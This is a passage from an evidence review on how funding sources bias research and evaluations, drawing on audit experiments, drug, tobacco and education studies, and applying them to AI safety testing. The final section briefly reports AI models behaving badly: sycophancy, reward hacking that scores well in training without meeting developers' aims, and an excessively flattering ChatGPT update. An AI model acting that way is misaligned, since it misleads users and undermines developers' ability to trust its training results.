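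Some agents had a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for further business. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even agents on a flat fee gave valuations that favoured their clients. However, the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed an effect of pay. The agents knew they might be biased but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

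In a third experiment, every agent was paid a flat fee, and some never met their clients while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. The bias persisted, though it was smaller among agents who never met their clients ($1.4 million, against $3.5 million for the rest). That difference could be due to chance.

Moore and colleagues' results suggest that evaluators who think of a company as their client can remain somewhat biased even when they would lose nothing by reporting against it. The researchers conclude that ending partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate the conflict. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, but the auditors there were reading instruments, while the accountants were judging cases chosen for their ambiguity.

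AI evaluation involves both kinds of work. Counting how many hacking tasks a model completes is more like taking a pollution reading. Judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate is more like deciding whether to approve unusual accounts, so the evaluator needs to be more independent of the company.

The agents in the laboratory had also argued for their clients before giving a private opinion, unlike an evaluator who only runs tests. The findings apply most directly to an organisation that helps a company with its safety plans and then assesses them, but they also apply to one that campaigns against a company and then rates it. A grant from a foundation with no stake in AI would not remove the problem in the second case, and could make it worse if the foundation supports the campaign.

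### Disclosing the conflict

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure, though cheap and popular, can have the opposite of its intended effect. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment, which used 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the guessers, saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for a guesser to read.

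In one condition, advisers earned more when the guesser was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guesser went too high, and in only one of those two did a note in large type disclose this incentive to the guesser. Advisers also recorded a private estimate, with a reward for accuracy. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average advice | Advice minus adviser's private estimate | Average guess | Average size of guesser's error |
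|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| A high guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| A high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Advisers may have expected guessers to discount their advice, and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned. The advice rose by $4, but the gap between the advice and the guess widened by only about $2.50, which was not a statistically significant change. Guessers made larger errors, and their average earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a jar, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance.

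Cain acknowledges a weakness in the design, which is that students tended to undervalue the jars even when they had no reason to mislead anyone. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and a guesser who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, about which participants had much better information. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,000 when their incentive was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time guessers discounted the disclosed advice significantly, which tended to make their guesses more accurate, but the advice they were discounting was also more inflated.

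A warning can also fail because people find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An estimate of a model's risks may therefore still sway a reader who knows that the model's company paid for it.

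*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice next to it. This is a good argument for funding a second, independent evaluation even where company-funded testing is acceptable, since the second report would help readers judge the first.

Sah and Loewenstein found in three experiments that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid a conflict of interest, because they then avoid it so that they have nothing to disclose. The students with the coin jars could not avoid the conflict. An AI evaluator that must publish its sources of income might, like those advisers, refuse company fees, but only if it can get money elsewhere. Disclosure rules and independent donors may therefore work better together than either would alone.

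Real disclosure laws have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reviews studies of American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. The federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies began paying more to fewer doctors. Another study found that where states published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less and those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Disclosure may deter people with little to gain from a conflict of interest while leaving the largest conflicts in place.

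### Whether readers care who paid

Even an honest evaluation is of little use if readers don't believe it. In 2012 Kesselheim and colleagues tested how funding affects doctors' trust in drug trials. Of the 503 American internal medicine specialists they approached, 269 took part, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Each read short summaries of three invented trials of drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary said about funding. Some summaries named a drug company with financial ties to the lead author, some named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and some disclosed no funder.

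The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they rated company-funded trials as less rigorous, had less confidence in the results and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested. They trusted NIH-funded trials most and were about twice as likely to prescribe drugs tested in them, according to Becker's ASC's *Physicians Don't Trust Studies Funded by Pharmaceutical Companies*. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors discounted high-quality and low-quality company studies to a similar degree.

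The Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012) reports that this result worried the researchers, who thought a trial's credibility should depend largely on its rigour rather than its funding. The reply in NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) seems persuasive. A company can compare its drug with a weak alternative, switch the outcome it reports or leave a bad trial unpublished, and the trial may still look rigorous in a summary. Readers who can't see those choices have reason to use the funder as a clue. So do readers of a short account of an AI evaluation, who rarely know which tests the evaluator dropped or how hard it tried to make the model misbehave.

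Two later trials did not find the same reaction. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed 354 French general practitioners one each of 75 real summaries of company-funded trials. A third of the doctors saw no mention of funding, a third saw the company's name, and a third saw both the name and the researchers' personal conflicts of interest. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw only the name were 0.2 points more confident in the conclusions than those who saw no mention of funding, and doctors who saw both were 0.4 points less confident. Neither difference was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect only a large effect, and its margins of error allow for a drop of more than a point when both are disclosed.

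A trial among Dutch psychiatrists, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, was more precise. Readers rated credibility at 4.64 on average with a statement of company funding and 4.76 without one, a difference that was again not significant. Whether the findings were positive or negative mattered much more. Readers gave negative findings 5.10 and positive ones 4.29, so they seem to have been wary of positive findings regardless of who funded the study.

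The results may differ partly because Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding, while the French doctors did not know what the researchers were comparing. Kesselheim's doctors also read three summaries, which made differences between funders easier to notice. If so, many readers overlook a line about funding until someone points it out. Rival companies, journalists and politicians often have a motive to point out who funds an AI evaluator, so its funding may matter most when its findings are in dispute.

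Kesselheim's experiment compared a company and a government agency as funders, and did not include a foundation. Its results support keeping company money away from research that has to persuade sceptical readers, but they give no reason to think readers would trust a private donor more than a public body. The readers were doctors, who have long experience of drug companies. People with less knowledge of AI companies might react differently. A direct test would show people the same AI safety report with the funding attributed to the developer, a government, a foundation with no stake in AI, or a donor with shares in the developer. It should also vary whether the report is reassuring, since the Dutch results suggest this could matter more than the funder.

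### From pollution readings to AI models

AI models are easier to recheck than factories in one respect, because a company can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while wastewater changes from day to day. Deciding which result is correct is harder. Gujarat's auditors and recheckers used the same equipment at the same points in the plant and compared their readings with a legal limit. The result of an AI test can depend on how testers phrase their requests, what tools they give the model and how long they persist. Two honest teams may therefore disagree, and a team that finds no dangerous ability may not have looked hard enough.

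This makes a bonus for accuracy risky. If pay depends on matching a second team's results, an evaluator who finds something hard to find could lose money because the second team missed it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever pays for the inspection secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. In AI, someone could plant a known flaw in a model and see whether evaluators find it. That would test their skill and honesty without anyone having to know the full truth about the model, although evaluators might get better at finding planted flaws than natural ones.

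Randomly assigning evaluators to AI companies is also harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could do the job. Far fewer organisations can test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and an evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is costly. Longer assignments would suit AI, but they would also give evaluators time to start thinking like the companies they work with, the danger Moore and colleagues describe.

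Although the audits were compulsory, roughly 30% of the plants filed no report in a given year under either system, and there are signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were among them. Auditors also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its cleaning equipment for the day. An AI company that controls access to its models has similar opportunities, regardless of how the evaluator is funded.

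The experiments support the "with safeguards" entries for testing models in the table of predictions from theory, provided that the company doesn't control who does the work and someone can repeat it. The support is weaker for checking companies' safety claims, because those checks depend heavily on judgement. Support for ratings of companies falls between the two, because anyone can recheck the public facts but not the weight the rater gives them. The Gujarat design is of little use for lawsuits, campaigns or help for whistleblowers, because they produce no measurement to recheck.

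## Comparisons of studies by funder in medicine, tobacco and education

Researchers can't assign funders to existing studies as they could in an experiment, so they gather studies of one question, sort them by funder and compare the conclusions. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, counts hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s, covering many thousands of clinical trials.

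Most of these comparisons express the gap between company-funded and other studies as a risk ratio or an odds ratio. A risk ratio is the share of company-funded studies that favour the company, divided by the share of other studies that do. An odds ratio is the same calculation with odds instead of shares, where a group's odds are its number of favourable studies divided by its number of unfavourable ones.

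The risk ratio and odds ratio calculated from the same data can be very different. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined 600 trials. Results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The risk ratio is about 1.15, but the odds ratio is 2.9.

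These figures are weak evidence of bias. Trials without company money can't serve as a comparison group, because they had no sponsor's product to favour. Researchers may also cite a trial more when the treatment worked, so the most-cited trials may be unusually positive regardless of who paid for them. Siena and colleagues write that their results do not necessarily prove bias.

The findings on openness are more worrying. A full protocol was available for 92% of the 303 trials with only industry funding, compared with 72% of the other 297. But only one of the 303 had data already available to others, compared with 15 of the 297. So outsiders could usually see what the researchers had planned, but could hardly ever rerun the analysis.

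### The gap in drug and device trials

The standard source on industry funding in medical research is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. It combines 75 papers, most of which had already compared many trials by funder. Company-funded studies of drugs and devices reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 60% of other studies favoured a treatment, about 76% of company-funded studies would. Company-funded studies also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

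The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They could conclude very little about harms, because only four papers compared harms by funder and the plausible range, 0.64 to 2.93, allows for a large effect in either direction. This gap matters for AI safety, where the usual question is whether a product is dangerous rather than whether it works.

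Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Reviewers of medical trials ask whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, how many patients dropped out, and whether the report left out planned outcomes. Company trials did no worse on any of these checks, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or staff from knowing who gets which treatment.

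The doctors in Kesselheim's experiment discounted rigorous company-funded trials about as much as sloppy ones. Cochrane's finding makes that look more reasonable, because a trial can pass the usual checks and still belong to a group whose results tend to favor the sponsor. A checklist for AI evaluations could miss the same problem if it covered only how well the testers ran their tests.

Some of the slant enters when researchers write up their results. Conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded studies than in other studies (risk ratio 0.83). That estimate comes from six papers, and its confidence interval extends up to 0.98, so the difference may be small.

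### Better drugs and easier comparisons

Companies might get better results even if the trials themselves are unbiased. A company may pay only for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work. It may also test its drug against a weak alternative, which gives an accurate result that is less useful to a doctor choosing between the best treatments. *Efficacy of Levetiracetam in Patients With Pediatric Epilepsy* reviewed 25 trials of one epilepsy drug and found a strong association between who paid for a trial and what the researchers compared the drug with.

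*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with both problems by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs with different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

The method also works for trials against a placebo. In trials involving the maker of paroxetine, another antidepressant, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% of those on the placebo did, a difference of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is therefore 14 points.

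Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial than when it was tested against the same alternative without its maker's involvement. It was also 43% more likely to show a statistically significant advantage. Adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market reduced the effect by less than a fifth.

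The gap was larger, at 83%, when Oostrom compared only industry-funded trials, in which either drug's maker might be the funder. Antidepressants account for most of the effect, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to show whether it holds for those drugs.

Oostrom also found that both innocent explanations are partly true, since companies do fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors. Cochrane's ratios mix the bias with these choices, so they don't measure its size. The gap among the most-cited trials could have the same explanations, so it doesn't establish bias. But Oostrom still found a substantial effect after accounting for both explanations.

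*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of cost-effectiveness studies, also found this pattern. Every company-sponsored study in it concluded that the sponsor's cholesterol drug was good value, even against competing drugs of the same type. Rival companies' drugs can't all be the best value, although the studies may have used different prices or patients.

### Trials that companies do not publish

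Most of the remaining effect seems to arise after a trial ends. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials and found that good results increased the chance of publication much more when the drug's maker was involved. Adding the unpublished trials to the analysis, counting each one once, reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%.

Many more trials are probably missing from the sample. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23%, or roughly one in four, had results in it. If each unpublished trial that Oostrom found represents four like it, the effect falls by about half. If the whole sample, published and unpublished, is only a quarter of all such trials, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%. Both estimates are rough, with large margins of error.

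Measured features of the trials, such as dosage, length and the patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and companies may have made favourable design choices that the data don't capture.

Since 2005 many leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect shrank after that date, and it was smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and habits changed in the same years, including a 2007 American law that requires researchers to report results, so registration may not explain all of the decline.

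This evidence supports the objection that the rules research is done under can matter more than who funds it. If companies bias the record mainly by withholding bad results, a public register of AI evaluations and a binding duty to publish all of them would remove much of the bias, even if companies still paid for the work. An evaluator whose client has editorial control is more exposed to this bias, however carefully it runs its tests.

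The medical comparisons also probably measure more than the effect of money. Sismondo points out that about 70–75% of the drug industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than to independent researchers. The companies and these contractors design, analyse and write up most of the trials, even when academics appear as authors. Documents from a lawsuit against Forest Laboratories showed that company employees had published conclusions about the antidepressant citalopram that the data could not support.

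So a "company-funded trial" in medicine is often one that the company runs. The nearest equivalent in AI is a company's test of its own model, or a test by a contractor who reports to it. A grant to a university team that controls its own work could affect the results much less, but most of these comparisons don't separate such grants from studies the company runs.

### Tobacco companies and the evidence on passive smoking

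Tobacco research is closer to AI safety in one respect, because the dispute was about whether the industry's product harms people. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors judged the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what Barnes and Bero were testing.

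Thirty-nine of the reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and 29 of those 39 were written by authors with links to the tobacco industry. An author counted as linked if the industry was known to have funded them or if they had taken part in events that it sponsored. In an analysis that also accounted for an article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, only the author's industry links predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 and a plausible range of 16.4 to 476.5. The size of the association is very uncertain, but even the bottom of the range would be very strong.

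A tobacco company can't explain this gap by saying it backed a better product, as a drug maker might, because all the reviewers were assessing the same kind of smoke. The industry's reviewers are also unlikely to have had different evidence, because the comparison allowed for topic and year. The main objections to the drug comparisons are therefore unlikely to account for this finding.

But it doesn't establish that money changed anyone's mind. The industry could have sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, the kind of selection Holman and Bruner modelled.

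Internal documents give more direct evidence of what the companies did. Davis (2008), in *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans*, used company papers and court testimony to trace two reports from the 1980s which concluded that advertising bans had not significantly reduced smoking. The reports appeared under an advertising association's name, with a marketing professor as editor, but British American Tobacco had secretly written them. An industry lobby group helped arrange for the professor to present the findings to Congress.

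Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, describe a 16-city study of smoke exposure that the cigarette maker RJ Reynolds originated and largely controlled. They say the study combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. They made these claims in a published dispute with the study's author, who they say did not contest the company's role.

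A comparison by funder can show that a literature is skewed, but documents like these are often the only way to find out how. Few companies would release them voluntarily, which is one reason lawsuits and whistleblowers matter for checking company-funded research.

Research on artificially sweetened drinks provides a smaller example, in which the industries funding it had opposing interests. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) examined 31 reviews of how these drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews with funding from the sweetener industry reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. All four reviews with funding from competitors, such as the sugar industry, reached unfavourable conclusions.

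Four reviews in each group are too few to measure the effect precisely. But if the pattern is real, funding from a rival AI company would not remove a conflict of interest. In 13 of the 31 reviews, authors had financial conflicts that they did not disclose.

### Education programmes and their developers

American schools with poor results must choose programmes backed by good evidence to qualify for some federal money, so a favourable study can be worth a lot to the company that sells a programme. In *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) compared effect sizes, which express pupils' gains relative to the normal spread of scores, in a federal collection of studies of reading and mathematics programmes. For the same programme, effects were 1.7 times as large in studies that developers ran or paid for as in independent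 studies.

Comparing studies of the same programme rules out better products as the explanation for the gap. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) also reports evidence from this research that the programmes developers evaluated were not simply more effective. But few programmes allow a direct comparison. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, which describes a 2019 draft of the study, lists 96 independent studies and 73 with a link to the developer, but only 18 programmes had both kinds.

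Part of the gap could still have another cause. An earlier analysis of 645 education studies, which Best Evidence Encyclopedia also summarises, found effects about twice as large in small studies as in large ones, and about twice as large on the experimenters' own tests as on independent tests. Wolf and colleagues adjusted for features of the studies and programmes that could influence the results, but such adjustments are rarely perfect. A developer may also train teachers more closely during its own study, in which case its pupils really would learn more than pupils elsewhere.

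Some practices behind the gap are harder to excuse. One researcher told a conference about a study that dropped struggling pupils who didn't finish the programme but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. Rebecca Wolf, who led the comparison of studies by funder, told The Hechinger Report that developers probably call a failed trial a "pilot" and file it away. She often had to contact researchers to learn who had paid them.

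Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing findings unpublished, as happened with antidepressants. They note that an independent researcher usually has a government or foundation funder who expects a report whatever the result. A company could accept the same obligation in a contract. Home-made tests are a separate problem, which AI companies share when they write the tests for their own safeguards. Even if an outsider publishes every result of such a test, the test is no harder to pass.

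### Comparisons that found no clear effect

Some reviews have found little difference between funders. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* (Mugambi, Musekiwa and colleagues, 2013) examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or with ingredients that feed them. Food companies supported 40, other funders supported 11, and 16 did not state a source. The funding source was not significantly associated with most outcomes or with the researchers' overall conclusions. The exceptions included conclusions about weight gain, but a review that tests many outcomes will usually find a few associations by chance.

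The non-industry group had only 11 trials, so a gap as large as Cochrane's would probably not have been statistically significant. The industry group also included trials to which companies had given only the product. If free formula influences researchers less than a full grant does, combining both kinds of trial would hide part of the effect.

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found almost identical effects in heart and diabetes trials with and without industry money, with a ratio of 1.01. This comparison had a similar weakness, since 88% of the trials had industry funding and the researchers acknowledge that the remaining group may have been too small to reveal a difference. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favoured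 the funder in 178 hand surgery trials.

*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the reverse: animal studies of cholesterol drugs showed larger benefits when no company had paid. This may be because companies use animal studies to decide whether to spend far more on human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost them money. Even so, 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

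These results make it unwise to discount all company-funded research equally, though they don't overturn the larger body of evidence. If the explanation for the animal studies is right, AI companies may also want accurate answers from tests that guide their own decisions. Their incentives change when the results go to regulators or customers.

### The missing comparison with foundations and governments

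Nearly all of this research compares industry with all other funders. Mugambi and colleagues, for example, put governments, universities and foundations into one group. Of the 54 trials in Oostrom's data that had no involvement from the maker of any drug they tested, government agencies funded 20. Another 32 listed no government or industry funding and had a first author at a university or hospital. Some of those 32 may have had foundation money, but Oostrom does not analyze foundation-funded trials separately.

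Sismondo argues that there is no reason to think non-industry money skews results in any consistent direction, so the gap between industry-funded and other studies must come from industry. This is plausible for most drugs. A health ministry rarely cares whether Effexor beats Prozac, and Oostrom notes that researchers who merely want a striking result could get it from either drug. But this is still an assumption, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning trials, warns that trials without industry money are also susceptible to bias.

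*What do letters to the editor publish about randomized controlled trials?* provides a rare count that separates government-funded trials from industry-funded ones. Its figures imply that about half of the 95 government-funded trials found a benefit, compared with about three-quarters of the 56 industry-funded trials. The industry trials tested drugs more often, so the two groups were not designed to answer the same questions. The figures also don't establish which group's results were closer to the truth.

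The assumption that funders outside industry are neutral is weaker for AI safety, where governments and donors may care a great deal about the results. Case reports offer better evidence on pressure by government funders, and researchers have begun to compare AI papers by funder. The medical comparisons can't show whether foundations are neutral, because they count foundation-funded studies as part of the unbiased baseline. If foundations favoured alarming findings, their influence would widen the gap between industry-funded studies and the rest, and readers would attribute the whole gap to industry.

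## Comparisons of AI research by funder

Medical researchers have compared studies' conclusions by funder hundreds of times. Comparisons of AI research are at a much earlier stage. Most count the researchers or papers with ties to technology companies, a few compare the topics that company and university researchers choose, and hardly any examine what those researchers conclude.

### How common company ties are

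*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, is an early count of industry funding among computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It used CVs and personal websites to identify funding from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Forty-nine of the professors had published at least one paper on the ethics of AI since 2015. Nineteen had received a grant or award from one of the companies, 14 had not, and 16 gave too little information to tell. Abdalla and Abdalla leave out those 16 and report 19 of 33, or 58%, but the true share of the 49 could be from 39% to 71%. If PhD funding and past jobs also count, at least 32 of the 49 had a tie to one of the companies.

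These figures measure exposure to company money, not its effect. One old award counts as much as a large current grant, and Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. Companies also don't seem to have favored ethicists much, since 52% of all computer science professors whose funding was known had received company money.

Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three large conferences held between 2015 and 2019 and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet about 15–20% of the papers by purely academic teams named a company in their acknowledgements. One of the conferences, NeurIPS, has required authors to disclose financial conflicts since 2020.

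A larger count covers natural language processing (NLP), the field behind today's chatbots. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. This measures employment, so it misses university teams with company grants. The result also depends heavily on the method. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) put the 2022 share at only 13.3% for the whole archive from which Bosten and Kleinberg drew their papers.

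Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured funding more directly by using the funders that authors acknowledge. Of 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022, about 10% had company funding, 51% had public or nonprofit funding, and the rest named no funder. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding. But the correlation between funding type and citations was only 0.133, so funding type accounts for less than 2% of the variation, not the 13.3% the paper reports. Gnewuch and Ruas also put governments and foundations in one group, as most of the medical comparisons do.

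Acknowledgements probably miss a lot of company funding. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found ties for 49% of the papers, but readers could have identified only 20% from the papers themselves. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. The 49% doesn't measure funding, because the most common tie was a past collaboration with a company's staff. But the public records used to find ties are also very incomplete. Compared with journal editors' CVs, they showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

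Disclosure can also fail in writing aimed at legislators. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that a 2024 article on science-based AI policy did not mention the company roles of five of its seventeen authors. The article later included a note that several authors had other affiliations, without saying which.

### Sound papers and missing questions

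If a company-funded paper wrongly reports that a model is safe, another team can repeat the test and publish a correction, but this is only possible for dangers that someone has already tested for.

Suppose a chatbot has ten harmful effects and its developer pays for careful research on the three it knows how to fix. Every paper may be accurate, but a legislator who reads them all will think the problems are few and manageable. Disclosing the funding wouldn't help much, because the legislator would learn who paid for the research but nothing about the other seven effects.

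*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls one version of this "industrial distraction". Coca-Cola, for example, paid for a lot of research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Inactivity does matter, but the research drew attention away from sugar. Technology companies have similarly supported research on how users spread misinformation, which puts less emphasis on the design of the companies' platforms.

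A company can also stop its staff from researching a risk. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegations that the company had hidden research on risks to children, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, some of the research may never have been done.

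Missing research does more harm when policymakers insist on evidence before they act. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect whatever researchers have not studied, and so rewards companies for withholding information. They want the first regulations to make companies disclose more.

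Rechecking company-funded studies corrects false conclusions but does nothing for neglected topics, which need a funder willing to pay for different questions.

### Which questions company researchers study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers from five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive".

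Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these areas. The table shows Strauss and colleagues' counts, which credit each institution with its share of a paper's authors, and each count as a share of the group's total output.

| Subject | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
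| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Financial uses | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| False statements and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Auditing and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these risks, but their breakdown is less damning. Companies lag in three areas, and one of those, medicine, is a natural subject for universities with hospitals and medical schools. Relative to their output, companies publish about twice as much as universities on false statements and coding errors, even though such errors embarrass them. One possible reason is that customers want an accurate product, whereas misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't paying for the product.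 Some of the counts are so small that a few papers would change the comparison.

Safety and reliability work also made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%). The companies concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release, and left most research on ethics and bias to the universities. Strauss and colleagues, whose study was funded by three foundations, attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to a preoccupation with existential risk, which some of the field's main private donors share. They sorted papers by the authors' employers, so the university papers include work funded by company grants.

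Some topics get little attention from anyone. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on the risks of AI to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the ten were about addiction, and none were about losing skills. They suspect that company incentives and academics' habit of following industry contribute to this gap, but they also note that these harms are hard to measure and that researchers need to publish quickly. They did not separate the papers by funder. If Gnewuch and Ruas's figures are a fair guide, public and nonprofit bodies fund about five times as many conference papers as companies do, so a lack of non-company money can't be the whole explanation.

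Interviews provide more direct evidence of motive. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One, from a company, said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies "just don't report anything". The published record fits this: developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. They had shown they could measure these costs, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

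Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the social media papers they studied into five groups by the earlier work the papers cited. Company ties were unusually common in the group on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in the group on how platforms work. The team could not tell whether the companies had changed researchers' interests or had chosen researchers who already had suitable ones, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. The result also suggests that broad subject labels can mislead, because a company may gladly support misinformation research that treats users' behaviour as the problem.

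### What companies publish against themselves

AI companies do publish findings that make them look bad. Early in 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used Claude for recruitment fraud, for developing malware and for running fake social media accounts to influence politics. Strauss and colleagues describe this report and also cite Anthropic's research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. In May 2025 OpenAI explained why it had released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrawn it within days. It admitted that its pre-release checks had not tested for sycophancy and that some of its testers had felt something was off.

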